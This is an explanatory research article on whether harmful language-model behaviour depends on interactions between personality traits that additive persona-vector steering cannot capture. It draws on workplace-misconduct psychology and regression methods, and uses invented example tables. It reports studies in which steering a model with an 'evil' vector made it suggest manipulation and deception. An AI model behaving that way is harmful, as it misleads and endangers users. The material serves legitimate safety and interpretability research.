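# Do harmful model behaviours depend on trait interactions that linear steering cannot capture?

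## Traits, interactions and steering vectors

A large language model is a neural network that learns to continue text and then, through further training, to act as an assistant. These assistants sometimes flatter the user, make up facts, or help with requests they should refuse. Researchers often describe such failures in terms of personality traits. A trait in a person is a lasting behavioural tendency, while a trait in a model is a tendency that a prompt, training or an intervention on the network's internal activity can strengthen or weaken. In activation steering, which is one such intervention, an engineer builds a vector for a trait and adds it to the numbers inside the network while the model writes. The engineer adjusts the strength of the trait by changing how much of the vector is added.

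With one vector per trait, personality becomes a row of sliders. Some personnel psychologists, however, hold that misconduct follows from how traits combine and not from single traits. If that were true of language models, someone who set each slider separately might miss exactly the combinations that do the damage. This worry runs together three questions:

1. Does harm depend on a combination of traits, beyond the sum of what each trait does by itself?
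2. Can adding vectors to a model produce such a dependence, or prevent it?
3. Can a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, detect it?

Experimenters can use prompts alone to study whether harm depends on a combination of traits, but the answer would not settle what steering can do. If harm does depend on a combination, additive steering might still reproduce it, because the added vectors pass through many nonlinear layers before the output. Steering might also fail when harm is a simple sum of trait effects, for example because a vector does not change the trait it is meant to change.

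The traits in the human research are mostly the Big Five: openness (curiosity and willingness to entertain new ideas), conscientiousness (diligence and self-control), extraversion (energy and sociability), agreeableness (kindness) and neuroticism (proneness to worry and low mood). Psychologists call low neuroticism emotional stability. Each trait is a continuous scale. The outcome studied is counterproductive work behaviour, meaning acts by employees that harm the organisation or the people in it. *Current Approaches, Typologies and Predictors of Deviant Work Behaviors* (Zappalà, Sbaa and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known typology that classifies these acts by target and severity. Long coffee breaks are a minor offence against the organisation and sabotage is a severe one, while gossip is a minor offence against colleagues and harassment is a severe one. The study protocol *Enhancing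 Personality Assessment in the Selection Context* lists conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability among the best predictors of such behaviour, along with honesty-humility, a trait from outside the Big Five. This list does not show whether the traits' effects simply add together or whether the effect of one trait depends on the level of another.

Studies of language models usually use the harmful-response rate as a proxy for misconduct, which is the share of a model's answers to harmful requests that a judge, typically another model, labels unsafe. The proxy is imperfect because a model that explains how to make a poison is doing what its user asked, while an employee who steals is acting against the employer. Agreeableness is associated with less misconduct at work, but in a model it may well mean more compliance and therefore more harm on this measure. Researchers who apply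 hypotheses from personnel psychology to models therefore need to check the expected direction of each trait first.

### Main effects and interactions

Take two traits and one outcome $y$. Let $x_1$ be 1 when the first trait is present and 0 when it is absent, and likewise $x_2$ for the second. The standard model is

$$y = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + b_3x_1x_2.$$

The product $x_1x_2$ equals 1 only when both traits are present, so $b_3$ is the effect of having both traits beyond the sum of their separate effects. The traits interact if $b_3$ is not zero, and otherwise their effects add. Interaction, which psychologists also call moderation, means that the effect of one trait changes with the level of the other.

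In this example with invented numbers, a team puts a model into four states and measures how often it responds harmfully in each. Carelessness means low conscientiousness, and callousness means low agreeableness.

| | Not callous ($x_2=0$) | Callous ($x_2=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Not careless ($x_1=0$) | 4% | 12% |
| Careless ($x_1=1$) | 10% | 30% |

Carelessness adds 6 percentage points when the model is not callous and 18 when it is. Its main effect is the average of those two figures, 12 points. By the same arithmetic the main effect of callousness is the average of 8 and 20, which is 14. The interaction contrast takes the outcome with both traits, subtracts the outcomes with each alone, and adds back the outcome with neither:

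$$30 - 10 - 12 + 4 = 12.$$

If the two traits' effects simply added, a baseline of 4% plus 6 points for carelessness and 8 for callousness would give 18%. The model with both traits reaches 30%, so the interaction adds 12 points. In the equation, $b_0=4$, $b_1=6$, $b_2=8$ and $b_3=12$.

With 0/1 coding, $b_1$ is 6, the effect of carelessness when callousness is absent, whereas the main effect of carelessness is 12. If the team codes absence and presence as $-\tfrac12$ and $+\tfrac12$ instead, $b_1$ and $b_2$ become the two main effects, 12 and 14, while $b_3$ stays at 12. So a published "effect of trait 1" from a model with a product term can mean either kind of effect, and the reader has to check the coding to know which.

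If the 30 in the table were 18, the interaction contrast would be zero. The careless and callous model would still be the worst of the four by a wide margin, and screening for that combination would still catch the most harmful state. A trait profile, meaning a pattern of high and low traits, can thus predict an outcome through a plain weighted sum. Finding that the worst offenders are low on both traits is therefore compatible with no interaction, and testing for one requires all four cells.

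Whether traits interact also depends on the scale used. In the original table, carelessness multiplies the harmful-response rate by 2.5 in both columns, from 4% to 10% and from 12% to 30%. This is an interaction of 12 percentage points, but there is no interaction on a ratio scale. Both scales are valid, but unless researchers choose one in advance, they can find an interaction or lose one by switching. Rates also cannot exceed 100%, which limits how large a combined effect can be. If one trait alone raised the rate from 4% to 60% and the other raised it from 4% to 70%, additive effects would require a rate of 126% for the pair, so the contrast would be negative whatever was happening inside the model.

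### How a steering vector is made

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long vector of numbers for each token position. Layer after layer updates that vector, and the final version yields a prediction of the next token. The running vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: each layer reads from it through a linear projection and adds its own result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

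$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention step, and where they leave out a rescaling operation for simplicity. Attention moves information between token positions. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately.

Steering looks natural because every component in this equation contributes by addition, so an engineer can add a vector too. But the components themselves are not linear. Attention weights come from a softmax, and the MLP applies a function such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, so doubling a layer's input does not in general double its output.

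Elhage and colleagues point out that information stays in the residual stream until a later layer deletes it, so a vector added at one layer remains available to the layers above. No operation on the stream singles out its individual coordinates, which is why researchers look for directions rather than single neurons. This approach rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space and that adding more of the direction strengthens the concept. Barez and colleagues find good support for a weak version, that some concepts work this way, and substantial evidence against the version that all concepts do.

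The best-known recipe for character traits comes from Chen and colleagues, who worked in Anthropic's Fellows program; Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) summarises the research. A steering vector is any direction that changes behaviour when added to the stream, and a persona vector is one built for a character trait. The input is only the trait's name and a description of it in ordinary language. From that, a strong language model writes the materials. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, who applied the pipeline to the Big Five, give the quantities:

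- five pairs of system prompts, one of each pair eliciting the trait and the other suppressing it;
- forty questions likely to bring the trait out, half for building the vector and half for checking it;
- a rubric by which a judge model scores trait expression from 0 to 100.

The target model then answers the questions under both kinds of prompt. A judge discards answers that fail to show the intended behaviour or that make no sense, a step that Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, call necessary for getting a meaningful direction. For each surviving answer the experimenter records the residual stream at a chosen layer, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The persona vector is the mean over the trait-expressing answers minus the mean over the others:

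$$v_\ell = \bar h_\ell^{+} - \bar h_\ell^{-}.$$

To steer, one adds a multiple of it at the same layer for every token the model generates:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha v_\ell.$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it.

The subtraction removes roughly what the two sets of answers have in common, such as the topic of the questions and the chat format. It does not remove other differences that accompany the trait, so if the evil answers are also shorter or more theatrical, the vector will partly reflect that. Each vector is also built with every other trait at whatever level the model has. A persona vector for carelessness is therefore more like the table's $b_1$ under 0/1 coding, which is the effect at one particular level of callousness, than like a main effect.

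### What persona vectors did for evil, sycophancy and hallucination

Chen and colleagues focused on evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up information) in two open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Steering with the evil vector made a model talk about unethical acts, the sycophancy vector made it fawn on the user, and the hallucination vector made it invent things. The effect also depended on the coefficient, which sets the strength of steering. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), steering towards evil at a coefficient of 0.5 makes the advice slightly less ethical but still largely helpful. At 1.5 the model suggests manipulation and deception, and at 2.5 it produces extreme content with apparent enthusiasm.

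Steering provides causal evidence, since the experimenter changes the activations and the behaviour changes as a result. The team also wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and measured how far the activations lay along the same vector before the model began its answer. This measurement predicted how strongly the answer would show the trait.

Their training experiments are more directly relevant to combinations of traits. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow dataset of wrong answers to maths problems made it more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucination. Traits can evidently move together, but this correlation does not show that they interact in their effect on harm. Subtracting the relevant vector after training reversed the change but reduced some of the model's general ability. Adding the vector during training, which reduced the training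 pressure to shift the model in that direction, limited the change with little or no loss on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The Anthropic team also used the vectors to find conversations in a collection of real chats that would push a model towards a trait if it trained on them.

Later work found that the recipe works much better for some traits than for others. When Feng and colleagues steered with a coefficient of 1, the score for carelessness rose from 2.8 to 83.8 out of 100. Self-interest, the low pole of agreeableness, rose from 7.7 to only 12.6, and reached 20.8 at a coefficient of 2. Dependability could hardly rise because it started at 93.5. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, ran the extraction on 53 traits and counted a trait as steerable if it began below 70 points and gained at least 10 on average. They found 28 steerable traits in Qwen3-8B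 and 18 in gpt-oss-20b; most of the rest already scored 70 or above. In gpt-oss-20b, the standard recipe produced no evil vector because the model refused to write the evil examples.

With steering, $x_1$ and $x_2$ can stand for either the coefficients, which the experimenter sets, or the trait levels, which a judge then measures, and the two can differ widely. The same coefficient can also shift activations by different amounts for different vectors. Moskvoretskii and colleagues partly address this by scaling each vector to a fixed fraction of the typical activation size at its layer, which makes the shifts comparable in size but not the resulting changes in behaviour.

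Additive steering with several traits adds the same weighted sum of their vectors for every input. With two vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ from the same layer, the four cells of the table correspond to four interventions: add nothing, add $\alpha_1v_1$, add $\alpha_2v_2$, or add $\alpha_1v_1+\alpha_2v_2$. The experimenter measures the harmful-response rate under each and computes the interaction contrast as before. If one vector barely changes its own trait, as with self-interest above, a contrast near zero is very weak evidence that the traits don't interact.

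Probes read a model's activations without changing them. A linear probe is a small classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight and predicts a property from the sum. Nonlinear probes add at least one hidden layer between the activations and the prediction. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) used linear probes to measure how well a linear boundary separates the classes at each layer of a network, and trained them without altering the network.

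A direction that detects a trait can fail to control it reliably. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), a study of the Big Five traits, found directions that detected personality-related signals but steered the model well in some contexts and poorly in others. Explicit personality cues in the prompt consistently overrode the steering. Barez and colleagues similarly warn that a probe can be highly accurate on a property that the rest of the network never uses.

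## Judging the human evidence on trait combinations and misconduct

Psychologists know a good deal about which single traits are associated with misconduct at work, but much less about whether those traits interact. Evidence for an interaction has to show that including it predicts misconduct better than the single traits do alone.

### What single traits predict

*A meta-analysis of the relations between personality and workplace deviance* (Pletzer, Bentvelzen and colleagues, 2019) pooled earlier studies on the subject. Workplace deviance is another name for counterproductive work behaviour. *Normal and Derailing Personality Predictors of Counterproductive Work Behaviors* (Boudreaux, Muller and colleagues, 2026) quotes the meta-analysis's correlations between deviance and each trait: −.37 for conscientiousness, −.36 for agreeableness, .19 for neuroticism, −.08 for openness and −.05 for extraversion.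 Together the five traits explain about 19% of the variance between people in how much they misbehave.

These correlations include a correction for measurement error. Questionnaires measure both traits and misconduct imperfectly, which pulls the observed correlation towards zero, so meta-analysts estimate what it would be with perfect measurement. *Clusters of General Counterproductive Behavior and Associated Personality Profiles* (Wilmot, Ones and Wiernik, 2026) reports an observed correlation of −.29 between conscientiousness and misconduct in its pooled data, and a corrected one of −.37.

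Together, the five traits explain 19% of the variance. If they were unrelated to each other, they would explain 31%, the sum of the squares of Pletzer's correlations. The figure is lower because the traits overlap. Conscientious people also tend to be agreeable and emotionally stable, so these traits partly account for the same variance, but this overlap is not evidence that they interact.

The main effects differ by target, as one would expect. In the figures Wilmot and colleagues collected, acts against the organisation correlate most strongly with conscientiousness (−.41, against −.32 for agreeableness), and acts against colleagues most strongly with agreeableness (−.39, against −.23 for conscientiousness). Most of this evidence comes from employees rating both their own personality and their own misconduct. When somebody else rates the misconduct, agreeableness and conscientiousness still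 predict it, but the correlations shrink to −.26 and −.22, and the correlation for emotional stability drops to −.06. Some of the original correlation probably reflects how people fill in questionnaires, although colleagues and supervisors also miss what employees do in private.

Pletzer and colleagues found that the HEXACO model, which has six traits including honesty-humility, explains 32% of the variance in workplace deviance, 13 percentage points more than the Big Five. Honesty-humility had the strongest relation to deviance of any trait in their analysis. The gain came from measuring different traits, not from adding interactions, so it is a useful comparison when judging how much interactions add.

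### Studies that tested pairs of traits

Two papers from 2011 are the usual evidence that traits interact in producing misconduct. Zhou, Meier and Spector (2014), in *The Role of Personality and Job Stressors in Predicting Counterproductive Work Behavior*, summarise one of them, by Jensen and Patel, who reported that every pairing of agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability predicted misconduct beyond the main effects. Employees high on both traits in a pair misbehaved least, but additive effects would produce that too, so the evidence for an interaction is the improvement over the main effects.

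In *Conscientiousness and agreeableness as moderators of the relationship between neuroticism and counterproductive work behaviors*, Bowling, Burns and colleagues (2011) tested a more specific hypothesis. They expected conscientiousness and agreeableness to restrain people, so that neuroticism would increase misconduct less in workers who were high on either trait. They called their work a constructive replication, which means that it repeats an earlier finding while changing some of the methods. Three independent samples supported the hypothesis. This is evidence that the effect exists and of its direction, but it doesn't show how much knowing about the effect would improve predictions of misconduct.

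Zhou and colleagues give much more detail, and their results fit poorly with both earlier papers. They recruited 932 employed people from classes at a large public university in the southern United States. Participants were 22 years old and worked 26 hours a week on average. They answered ten questions on each of the same three traits and reported how often they had committed each of 45 acts, from stealing from the employer to verbally abusing someone. They also reported two job stressors, conflict with other people at work and organisational constraints such as poor equipment. The researchers expected stressors to provoke the most misconduct in employees who were low in emotional stability and also low in either agreeableness or conscientiousness.

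Each regression contained two traits and one stressor, then their pairwise products, and then the product of all three. There were eight regressions, covering two pairs of traits, two stressors, and separate scores for acts against the organisation and acts against people.

Agreeableness and emotional stability did not interact. In the four regressions that included both, the standardised coefficient of their product was between −.01 and .02. Conscientiousness and emotional stability interacted in three of four regressions, with coefficients of −.04 to −.08. Emotional stability was associated with less misconduct mainly among conscientious employees, the opposite of the pattern in the 2011 papers, which had found that it mattered most among the less conscientious. This interaction disappeared when Zhou and colleagues entered one product at a time, and they wrote that they had failed to replicate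 the earlier results.

The products of all three variables, which the study was designed to test, did not do much better. Four of the eight were significant. Two supported the hypothesis, with conflict provoking the most misconduct in employees who were both disagreeable and emotionally unstable. The other two contradicted it, because constraints provoked the most misconduct in employees who were careless and emotionally *stable*. Each of the four explained only about 1% more of the variance, or less. Acts against the organisation and acts against people correlated at .84 in this sample, so the four significant results are closer to two separate findings, one supporting the hypothesis and one contradicting it.

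The largest interactions in the study were between one trait and one stressor. The coefficient for agreeableness and conflict was −.18 for acts against the organisation and −.27 for acts against people, so disagreeable employees responded to conflict with much more misconduct than agreeable ones. The coefficients for conscientiousness were similar. Together, the pairwise products explained an additional 2 to 7 percentage points of variance, and judging by the coefficients, nearly all of that came from combinations of traits and stressors. For a language model, the obvious counterpart of a stressor is the prompt. A persona vector could have a much larger effect on some requests than on others even if no two traits interact, and a test that averages over requests would not show this.

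The remaining study pairs personality with intelligence. Psychologists have long expected general mental ability, which intelligence tests measure, to reduce misconduct because able people should foresee the consequences. An earlier meta-analysis found no clear relationship. In *Revisiting the inhibitory effect of general mental ability on counterproductive work behavior*, Harris-Watson, Miller and Carter (2025) argue that foresight can only hold back someone who is tempted. They therefore expect ability to matter only in people low in stability, a "meta-trait" that combines conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability. They attribute the lack of an overall relationship to employers' tendency to select for these traits, directly or through employment history, which leaves few people low in stability in samples of working adults.

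Harris (2020) tested the same hypothesis in a dissertation, *The Inhibitory Effect of General Mental Ability on the Link Between Personality*. In the first study, 1,412 full-time workers in the United States, recruited through an online platform, solved visual pattern puzzles, answered about ten questions per trait and reported their own misconduct. Ability and stability interacted (standardised coefficient .06, p = .010), and higher ability was associated with less misconduct only among people low in stability. The results were similar for conscientiousness (.07) and emotional stability (.06) taken separately, but fell slightly short of significance for agreeableness (.05, p = .064). A second study with a new sample also supported the hypothesis.

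This is the best-supported interaction of the group. Theory predicted its shape, and it appeared in two large samples. Harris also included squared terms in the regressions, which helps to avoid mistaking a curved effect of one trait for an interaction between two. The interaction is still tiny, explaining only about 0.4% of the variance. That figure is the square of its coefficient, .06, which is a good approximation when two standardised predictors are roughly unrelated. Mental ability is also not a personality trait, so the finding does little to show that personality traits interact with each other.

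Most of these results also share a measurement problem. In the interactions that fit the original hypothesis, one risk factor matters more when another is present. Misconduct questionnaires produce that pattern fairly easily because most people answer "never" to most items. In Zhou's sample, the average score for acts against people was 1.27 on a scale from 1 to 5. An agreeable, conscientious employee already scores near the bottom, so emotional stability cannot lower the score much further, while the score of an employee who is low on both traits has plenty of room to fall. As in the invented table of harmful-response rates, an interaction in the raw scores could disappear when the scores are converted to logarithms.

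Boudreaux and colleagues log-transformed their misconduct scores because of this skew, but their regressions contain only main effects. Harris estimated an underlying tendency from the pattern of answers, which probably reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Harmful-response rates in a well-aligned model have the same problem, since they also start near zero.

### How often trait interactions hold up

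Published studies are a poor guide to how common trait interactions are, because researchers who look for one and find nothing often do not publish. *How (Un)Common Are Personality Trait-by-Trait Interactions?* (Vize, Sharpe and colleagues, 2023) avoided this bias by testing every pair of Big Five traits. It was a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before the results were known. The study used data from the Life Outcomes of Personality Replication project on 75 outcomes, including life satisfaction, occupational interests and violent behaviour. With ten trait pairs, there were 750 possible interactions.

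The team split the data at random into two halves, with at least 1,350 people per outcome in each, and ran all 750 tests in both. An interaction counted as strongly replicated if it was significant in both halves, had the same sign and was of similar size. Only 40 interactions (5.33%) met this standard. The typical one explained a further 1% of the variance beyond the main effects, and the largest explained a further 2%. Without the replication requirement, the control variables and the correction for multiple testing, 132 interactions would have been significant in at least one half, and a researcher with half the data and a flexible analysis plan could have published many of them.

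If there were no interactions and each test had the usual 5% chance of a false alarm, about 73 of the 750 would be significant in at least one half, and about one would be significant in both halves with the same sign. These figures are rough because the tests are not independent, but 40 is far more than chance would produce, so some trait interactions are evidently real.

The procedure would also have missed some real interactions. Each half of the sample had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 1%. The chance of detecting an effect of exactly that size in both halves could be as low as 64%, and smaller effects would be missed more often. So 5% is a sensible estimate of the share of interactions large enough to replicate in samples of this size, but the share that exist is probably higher.

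Vize and colleagues suggest that psychologists should consider whether to continue testing for trait interactions. That may go a little far, but their criticism of the theories behind such tests is hard to answer. People often state the hypothesis as "individuals low in both agreeableness and conscientiousness will be especially antisocial", but two main effects would predict that without any interaction.

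Their result covers 75 outcomes, most of them unrelated to work, and interactions might replicate more often for misconduct than for, say, occupational interests. Still, it changes how one should read the studies from 2011. An interaction with one supportive paper, one constructive replication and one failure with the sign reversed looks a lot like a finding that the safeguards would have removed.

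### Why a trait profile is not an interaction

Wilmot and colleagues drew on far more data than any of these studies. They gathered 46 articles reporting meta-analyses of the Big Five and some form of counterproductive behaviour. The articles cover 62 variables, more than 1,200 studies and over 850,000 participants, and extend well beyond the workplace to cheating in exams, aggressive driving and problem gambling. For each variable, the team separated how well behaviour was predicted by level (how high a person's traits are overall) from how well it was predicted by pattern (which traits are high relative to the others). They concluded that pattern accounted for most of the prediction.

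*The Personality Patterns That Predict Counterproductive Behavior* (Wilmot, 2026), an article for managers, says that the risk of misconduct has less to do with low scores on single traits than with how traits "interact in combination", and recommends that employers screen for profiles. Taken literally, that claim should worry someone who steers a model one trait at a time, but the analysis of 850,000 people behind it contains no interactions.

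The method is criterion profile analysis, which the researchers themselves describe as a regression-based procedure. It begins with an ordinary weighted sum. A person has scores $x_1,\dots,x_p$ on $p$ traits, the regression gives each trait a weight $b_j$, and the prediction is $\sum_j b_jx_j$. Let $\bar b$ be the average weight and $\bar x$ the person's average score. Each weight is then $\bar b$ plus a deviation, and each score is $\bar x$ plus a deviation. Multiplying these out gives four terms, and two of them vanish because deviations from an average sum to zero. What remains is

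$$\sum_j b_jx_j = p\,\bar b\,\bar x + \sum_j (b_j-\bar b)(x_j-\bar x).$$

The first term on the right is the level effect, which depends only on the person's average score. The second is the pattern effect, which is large when the person scores high on the traits with above-average weights and low on the others. The equation holds exactly for any weights and scores, so the right-hand side adds no information to the plain sum on the left. The pattern effect multiplies each trait by a fixed weight, so it is not an interaction, which would require multiplying two traits together.

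To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose the weights for predicting misconduct are −0.1 for emotional stability, −0.3 for agreeableness and −0.2 for conscientiousness, which average −0.2. Ann and Ben both have an average trait score of −1.

| | Emotional stability | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Level effect | Pattern effect | Predicted misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
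| Ann | 1 | −2 | −2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Ben | −2 | 1 | −2 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.3 |

The level effect is $3\times(-0.2)\times(-1)=0.6$ for both Ann and Ben. For Ann, the weights deviate from their mean by 0.1, −0.1 and 0, and her scores deviate from theirs by 2, −1 and −1, so the pattern effect is $0.2+0.1+0=0.3$. Her two effects add up to 0.9, the same as the plain weighted sum, $-0.1+0.6+0.4$. Ann's predicted misconduct is three times Ben's although their traits are equally low on average, and in that sense her combination of traits matters.

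If Ann and Ben each become one point more conscientious, predicted misconduct falls by 0.2 for both, whatever their other traits, so the traits do not interact in this regression. If the regression also contained a term such as $0.05\times\text{agreeableness}\times\text{conscientiousness}$, the same change would lower predicted misconduct by 0.3 for Ann but only 0.15 for Ben.

Wilmot and colleagues confirm this reading in the article's supplement. They note that the square of the level effect equals the variance explained by a regression that gives every trait the same weight, and the square of the pattern effect equals the additional variance explained when each trait gets its own best weight. A large pattern effect therefore means that the traits have unequal weights, which can happen even when only one trait matters. If five traits are uncorrelated and only conscientiousness predicts misconduct,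 equal weights capture one fifth of the explainable variance and the pattern effect accounts for the other four fifths. An analyst would report that the pattern dominates, even though screening for conscientiousness alone would work as well as screening for all five traits.

These data also could not have revealed an interaction. The inputs are correlations between each trait and each outcome, and correlations among the traits. Estimating an interaction requires knowing how the *product* of two traits relates to the outcome, and neither set of correlations includes that. Having 850,000 participants makes the estimates of the main effects and profiles more precise, but provides no evidence for or against interactions.

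For misconduct at work, the pattern is not particularly mysterious. From the supplement's correlations one can work out approximate regression weights:

- emotional stability: −.06
- agreeableness: −.26
- conscientiousness: −.27
- extraversion: +.05
- openness: −.06

Agreeableness and conscientiousness account for most of the prediction, as they did in Pletzer's meta-analysis, but the two results are hardly independent because Wilmot and colleagues took most of their samples on overall work misconduct from Pletzer. For overall misconduct, the level effect (−.35) is stronger than the pattern effect (.27), so the claim that patterns dominate does not hold for this outcome either. The pattern effect is stronger than the level effect when the team separates acts against the organisation (.38 versus −.27) from acts against colleagues (.34 versus −.24). With the HEXACO traits, level explains slightly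 more variance than pattern on average across the 13 variables that the team analysed.

The four clusters group behaviours rather than people, although Wilmot calls them four flavours of "bad apples": drifters, escapists, rule breakers and bullies. Two behaviours belong to the same cluster if the regressions that predict them have similar patterns of weights. The table gives the average pattern in each cluster, as deviations from the average weight. These averages include some related outcomes, such as accidents and leaving a job.

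| Cluster | Emotional stability | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsive disinhibition (e.g. absenteeism, gambling) | −.06 | .02 | −.11 | .15 | .01 |
| Avoidant disinhibition (e.g. substance use to cope) | −.25 | −.01 | .00 | .13 | .13 |
| Institutional antagonism (e.g. cheating, acts against an employer) | .07 | −.11 | −.17 | .15 | .05 |
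| Interpersonal antagonism (e.g. aggression, acts against colleagues) | −.02 | −.23 | −.02 | .21 | .05 |

The deviations are measured from an average weight that is usually negative, so extraversion's clearly positive deviation in every row does not show that extraverts misbehave. For misconduct at work, a deviation of .17 corresponds to an actual weight of only about .05.

The clusters do show that different kinds of misconduct have different trait profiles. Bullying is associated with low agreeableness, and rule-breaking more with low conscientiousness. If something similar held for language models, a single "harm" score would mix outcomes that need different weights on the traits, and an engineer might want a separate correction for each kind of harm.

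Linear steering can handle each of those corrections. Suppose that harm in a model depended on its traits through a weighted sum with weights $b_j$, and that each persona vector $v_j$ shifted its own trait as intended. Then

$$v=\sum_j b_jv_j$$

is one fixed vector, and subtracting a multiple of it moves every trait in the direction that lowers harm, in proportion to how much the trait matters. A model that resembles Ann and a model that resembles Ben would need the same vector. They might need different amounts of it. The human weights themselves would probably not transfer, but weights estimated on the model would serve the same purpose. So a profile effect is no objection to linear steering, however important the configuration of traits turns out to be.

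If traits truly interact, no single set of weights suits every starting point. Research on employees cannot show whether a fixed sum of steering vectors could still produce or prevent the interaction's effect in a model.

### How large an interaction to expect

The human evidence gives good reason to expect traits to have main effects in a model, and some reason to expect a weighted sum of traits to capture much of their combined effect. A reasonable starting guess is that interactions between personality traits explain on the order of 1% of variance, but the evidence doesn't support a guess about their sign. Studies of conscientiousness and emotional stability, the pair with the most specific theory behind it, have found interactions in both directions.

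Comparing 1% with 19% slightly exaggerates the difference, because the 19% is based on corrected correlations and the 1% increment is based on uncorrected questionnaire scores. Vize and colleagues note that if two scales each have a reliability of .80, their product has a reliability of about .64. Correcting for that would raise the 1% to roughly 1.6%, which is still about an eighth of the 13 percentage points that Pletzer and colleagues gained by switching to the HEXACO traits. If models are anything like employees, a set of persona vectors that fails to control harmful behaviour is more likely to be missing a trait, with dishonesty the obvious candidate, than an interaction.

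However, an interaction that explains little variance can still have a fairly large effect in extreme cases. An increment of 1% corresponds to a standardised coefficient of about .1 for the product term. With the weights above, for someone one standard deviation below average in both agreeableness and conscientiousness, the main effects raise misconduct by 0.53 standard deviations and the interaction adds 0.1. At two standard deviations below average on both, the main effects add 1.06 and the interaction adds 0.4, which is large enough to matter when screening for serious misconduct. Very few people are that extreme on both traits, so they contribute little to the variance in a survey.

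Vize and colleagues mention this shortage of extreme scores as one reason field studies struggle to detect interactions. Experimenters can avoid it by choosing the trait levels themselves. A steering experiment can steer a model to very low levels of both traits and test that combination as often as any other, so an interaction that is negligible among employees could be quite visible there, if it exists in models at all.

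## Fitting a moderation model

The standard test for an interaction is moderated regression, an ordinary regression that includes the product of two traits as a predictor. Fitting the model takes a line of code, but it is harder to choose a scale for the outcome and rule out other reasons the product term's coefficient might differ from zero.

### One regression, step by step

Suppose a team wants to know whether carelessness and callousness interact in making a language model harmful. The team writes system prompts that set each trait at level 1, 2 or 3. That makes nine combinations, with 20 prompts for each. A judge model then scores the answers under each prompt for harmfulness, from 0 to 100. These are the average scores, with invented numbers:

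| | Callousness 1 | Callousness 2 | Callousness 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness 1 | 19 | 24 | 29 |
| Carelessness 2 | 22 | 30 | 38 |
| Carelessness 3 | 25 | 36 | 47 |

The first step is to choose the outcome, here the judge's score, before seeing any results. Next, the team centres the traits by subtracting the average level, which is 2, so that $x_1$ (carelessness) and $x_2$ (callousness) both run from −1 to 1. It then fits the main effects alone:

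$$\hat y = 30 + 6x_1 + 8x_2.$$

If the 180 scores have a variance of 200, this equation explains a third of it, so $R^2=.333$. Now the team adds the product term:

$$\hat y = 30 + 6x_1 + 8x_2 + 3x_1x_2.$$

$R^2$ rises to .353. The gain of .020 is what the interaction explains beyond the main effects, and $f^2$ compares that gain with the variance that remains unexplained:

$$f^2=\frac{R^2_{\text{with product}}-R^2_{\text{without}}}{1-R^2_{\text{with product}}}=\frac{.020}{.647}=.031.$$

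Rimpler, Kiers and van Ravenzwaaij (2025), in *To interact or not to interact*, give the usual benchmarks for $f^2$ as .02 for a small effect, .15 for medium and .35 for large. If main effects explain 19% of the variance and an interaction adds 1%, roughly what the human evidence suggests, the interaction's $f^2$ is about .013, which is below the benchmark for a small effect.

Centring matters for reading the equation, though not for testing the interaction. On the original 1-to-3 levels, with $c$ for carelessness and $k$ for callousness, exactly the same fit is

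$$\hat y = 14 + 0c + 2k + 3ck.$$

As with 0/1 coding, the zero is the effect of carelessness when callousness is 0. That level does not exist on this scale, so the zero does not mean that carelessness has no effect. Rimpler and colleagues explain that centring does not change the interaction estimate, its precision or $R^2$, although many researchers centre because they think it makes the estimate more stable.

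The last step is to plot simple slopes, which are the effects of one trait at chosen levels of the other. The slope of carelessness is $6+3x_2$, so it is 3 at low callousness, 6 in the middle and 9 at high callousness. The graph shows three straight lines that spread apart to the right. When the moderator is continuous, researchers usually draw the lines at its mean and one standard deviation either side. They should check that the data contain cases at those levels, because the equation gives a slope even for combinations that nobody observed. It also helps to plot the raw averages on the same graph, since $f^2$ does not show the shape of an interaction.

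Comparing correlations cannot replace this procedure. "Callousness matters more in careless models" could mean that harm rises more steeply with callousness in those models, or that harm correlates more strongly with callousness. Rohrer and Arslan (2021) show that one can be true without the other, because a correlation depends on the spread of both variables as well as on the slope. If careless models behave more erratically, callousness will correlate less with harm among them even when its effect is the same.

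### Choosing the scale

If a model answers harmfully 5% of the time with neither of two traits, 10% with either one alone and 19% with both, the interaction contrast in probability is $.19-.10-.10+.05=.04$.

The odds of a harmful answer are the probability of a harmful answer divided by the probability of a harmless one. Here they are 1/19 with neither trait, 1/9 with either one and 19/81 with both. Each trait multiplies the odds by 19/9, whether or not the other is present, so the interaction is exactly zero in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). An analyst who uses ratios of probabilities gets a third answer, because the second trait doubles the probability of a harmful answer on its own but multiplies it by only 1.9 when the first is present.

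| Scale | Neither | Either one | Both | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | .05 | .10 | .19 | .04 |
| Log-odds | −2.94 | −2.20 | −1.45 | 0 |
| Log of probability | −3.00 | −2.30 | −1.66 | −.05 |

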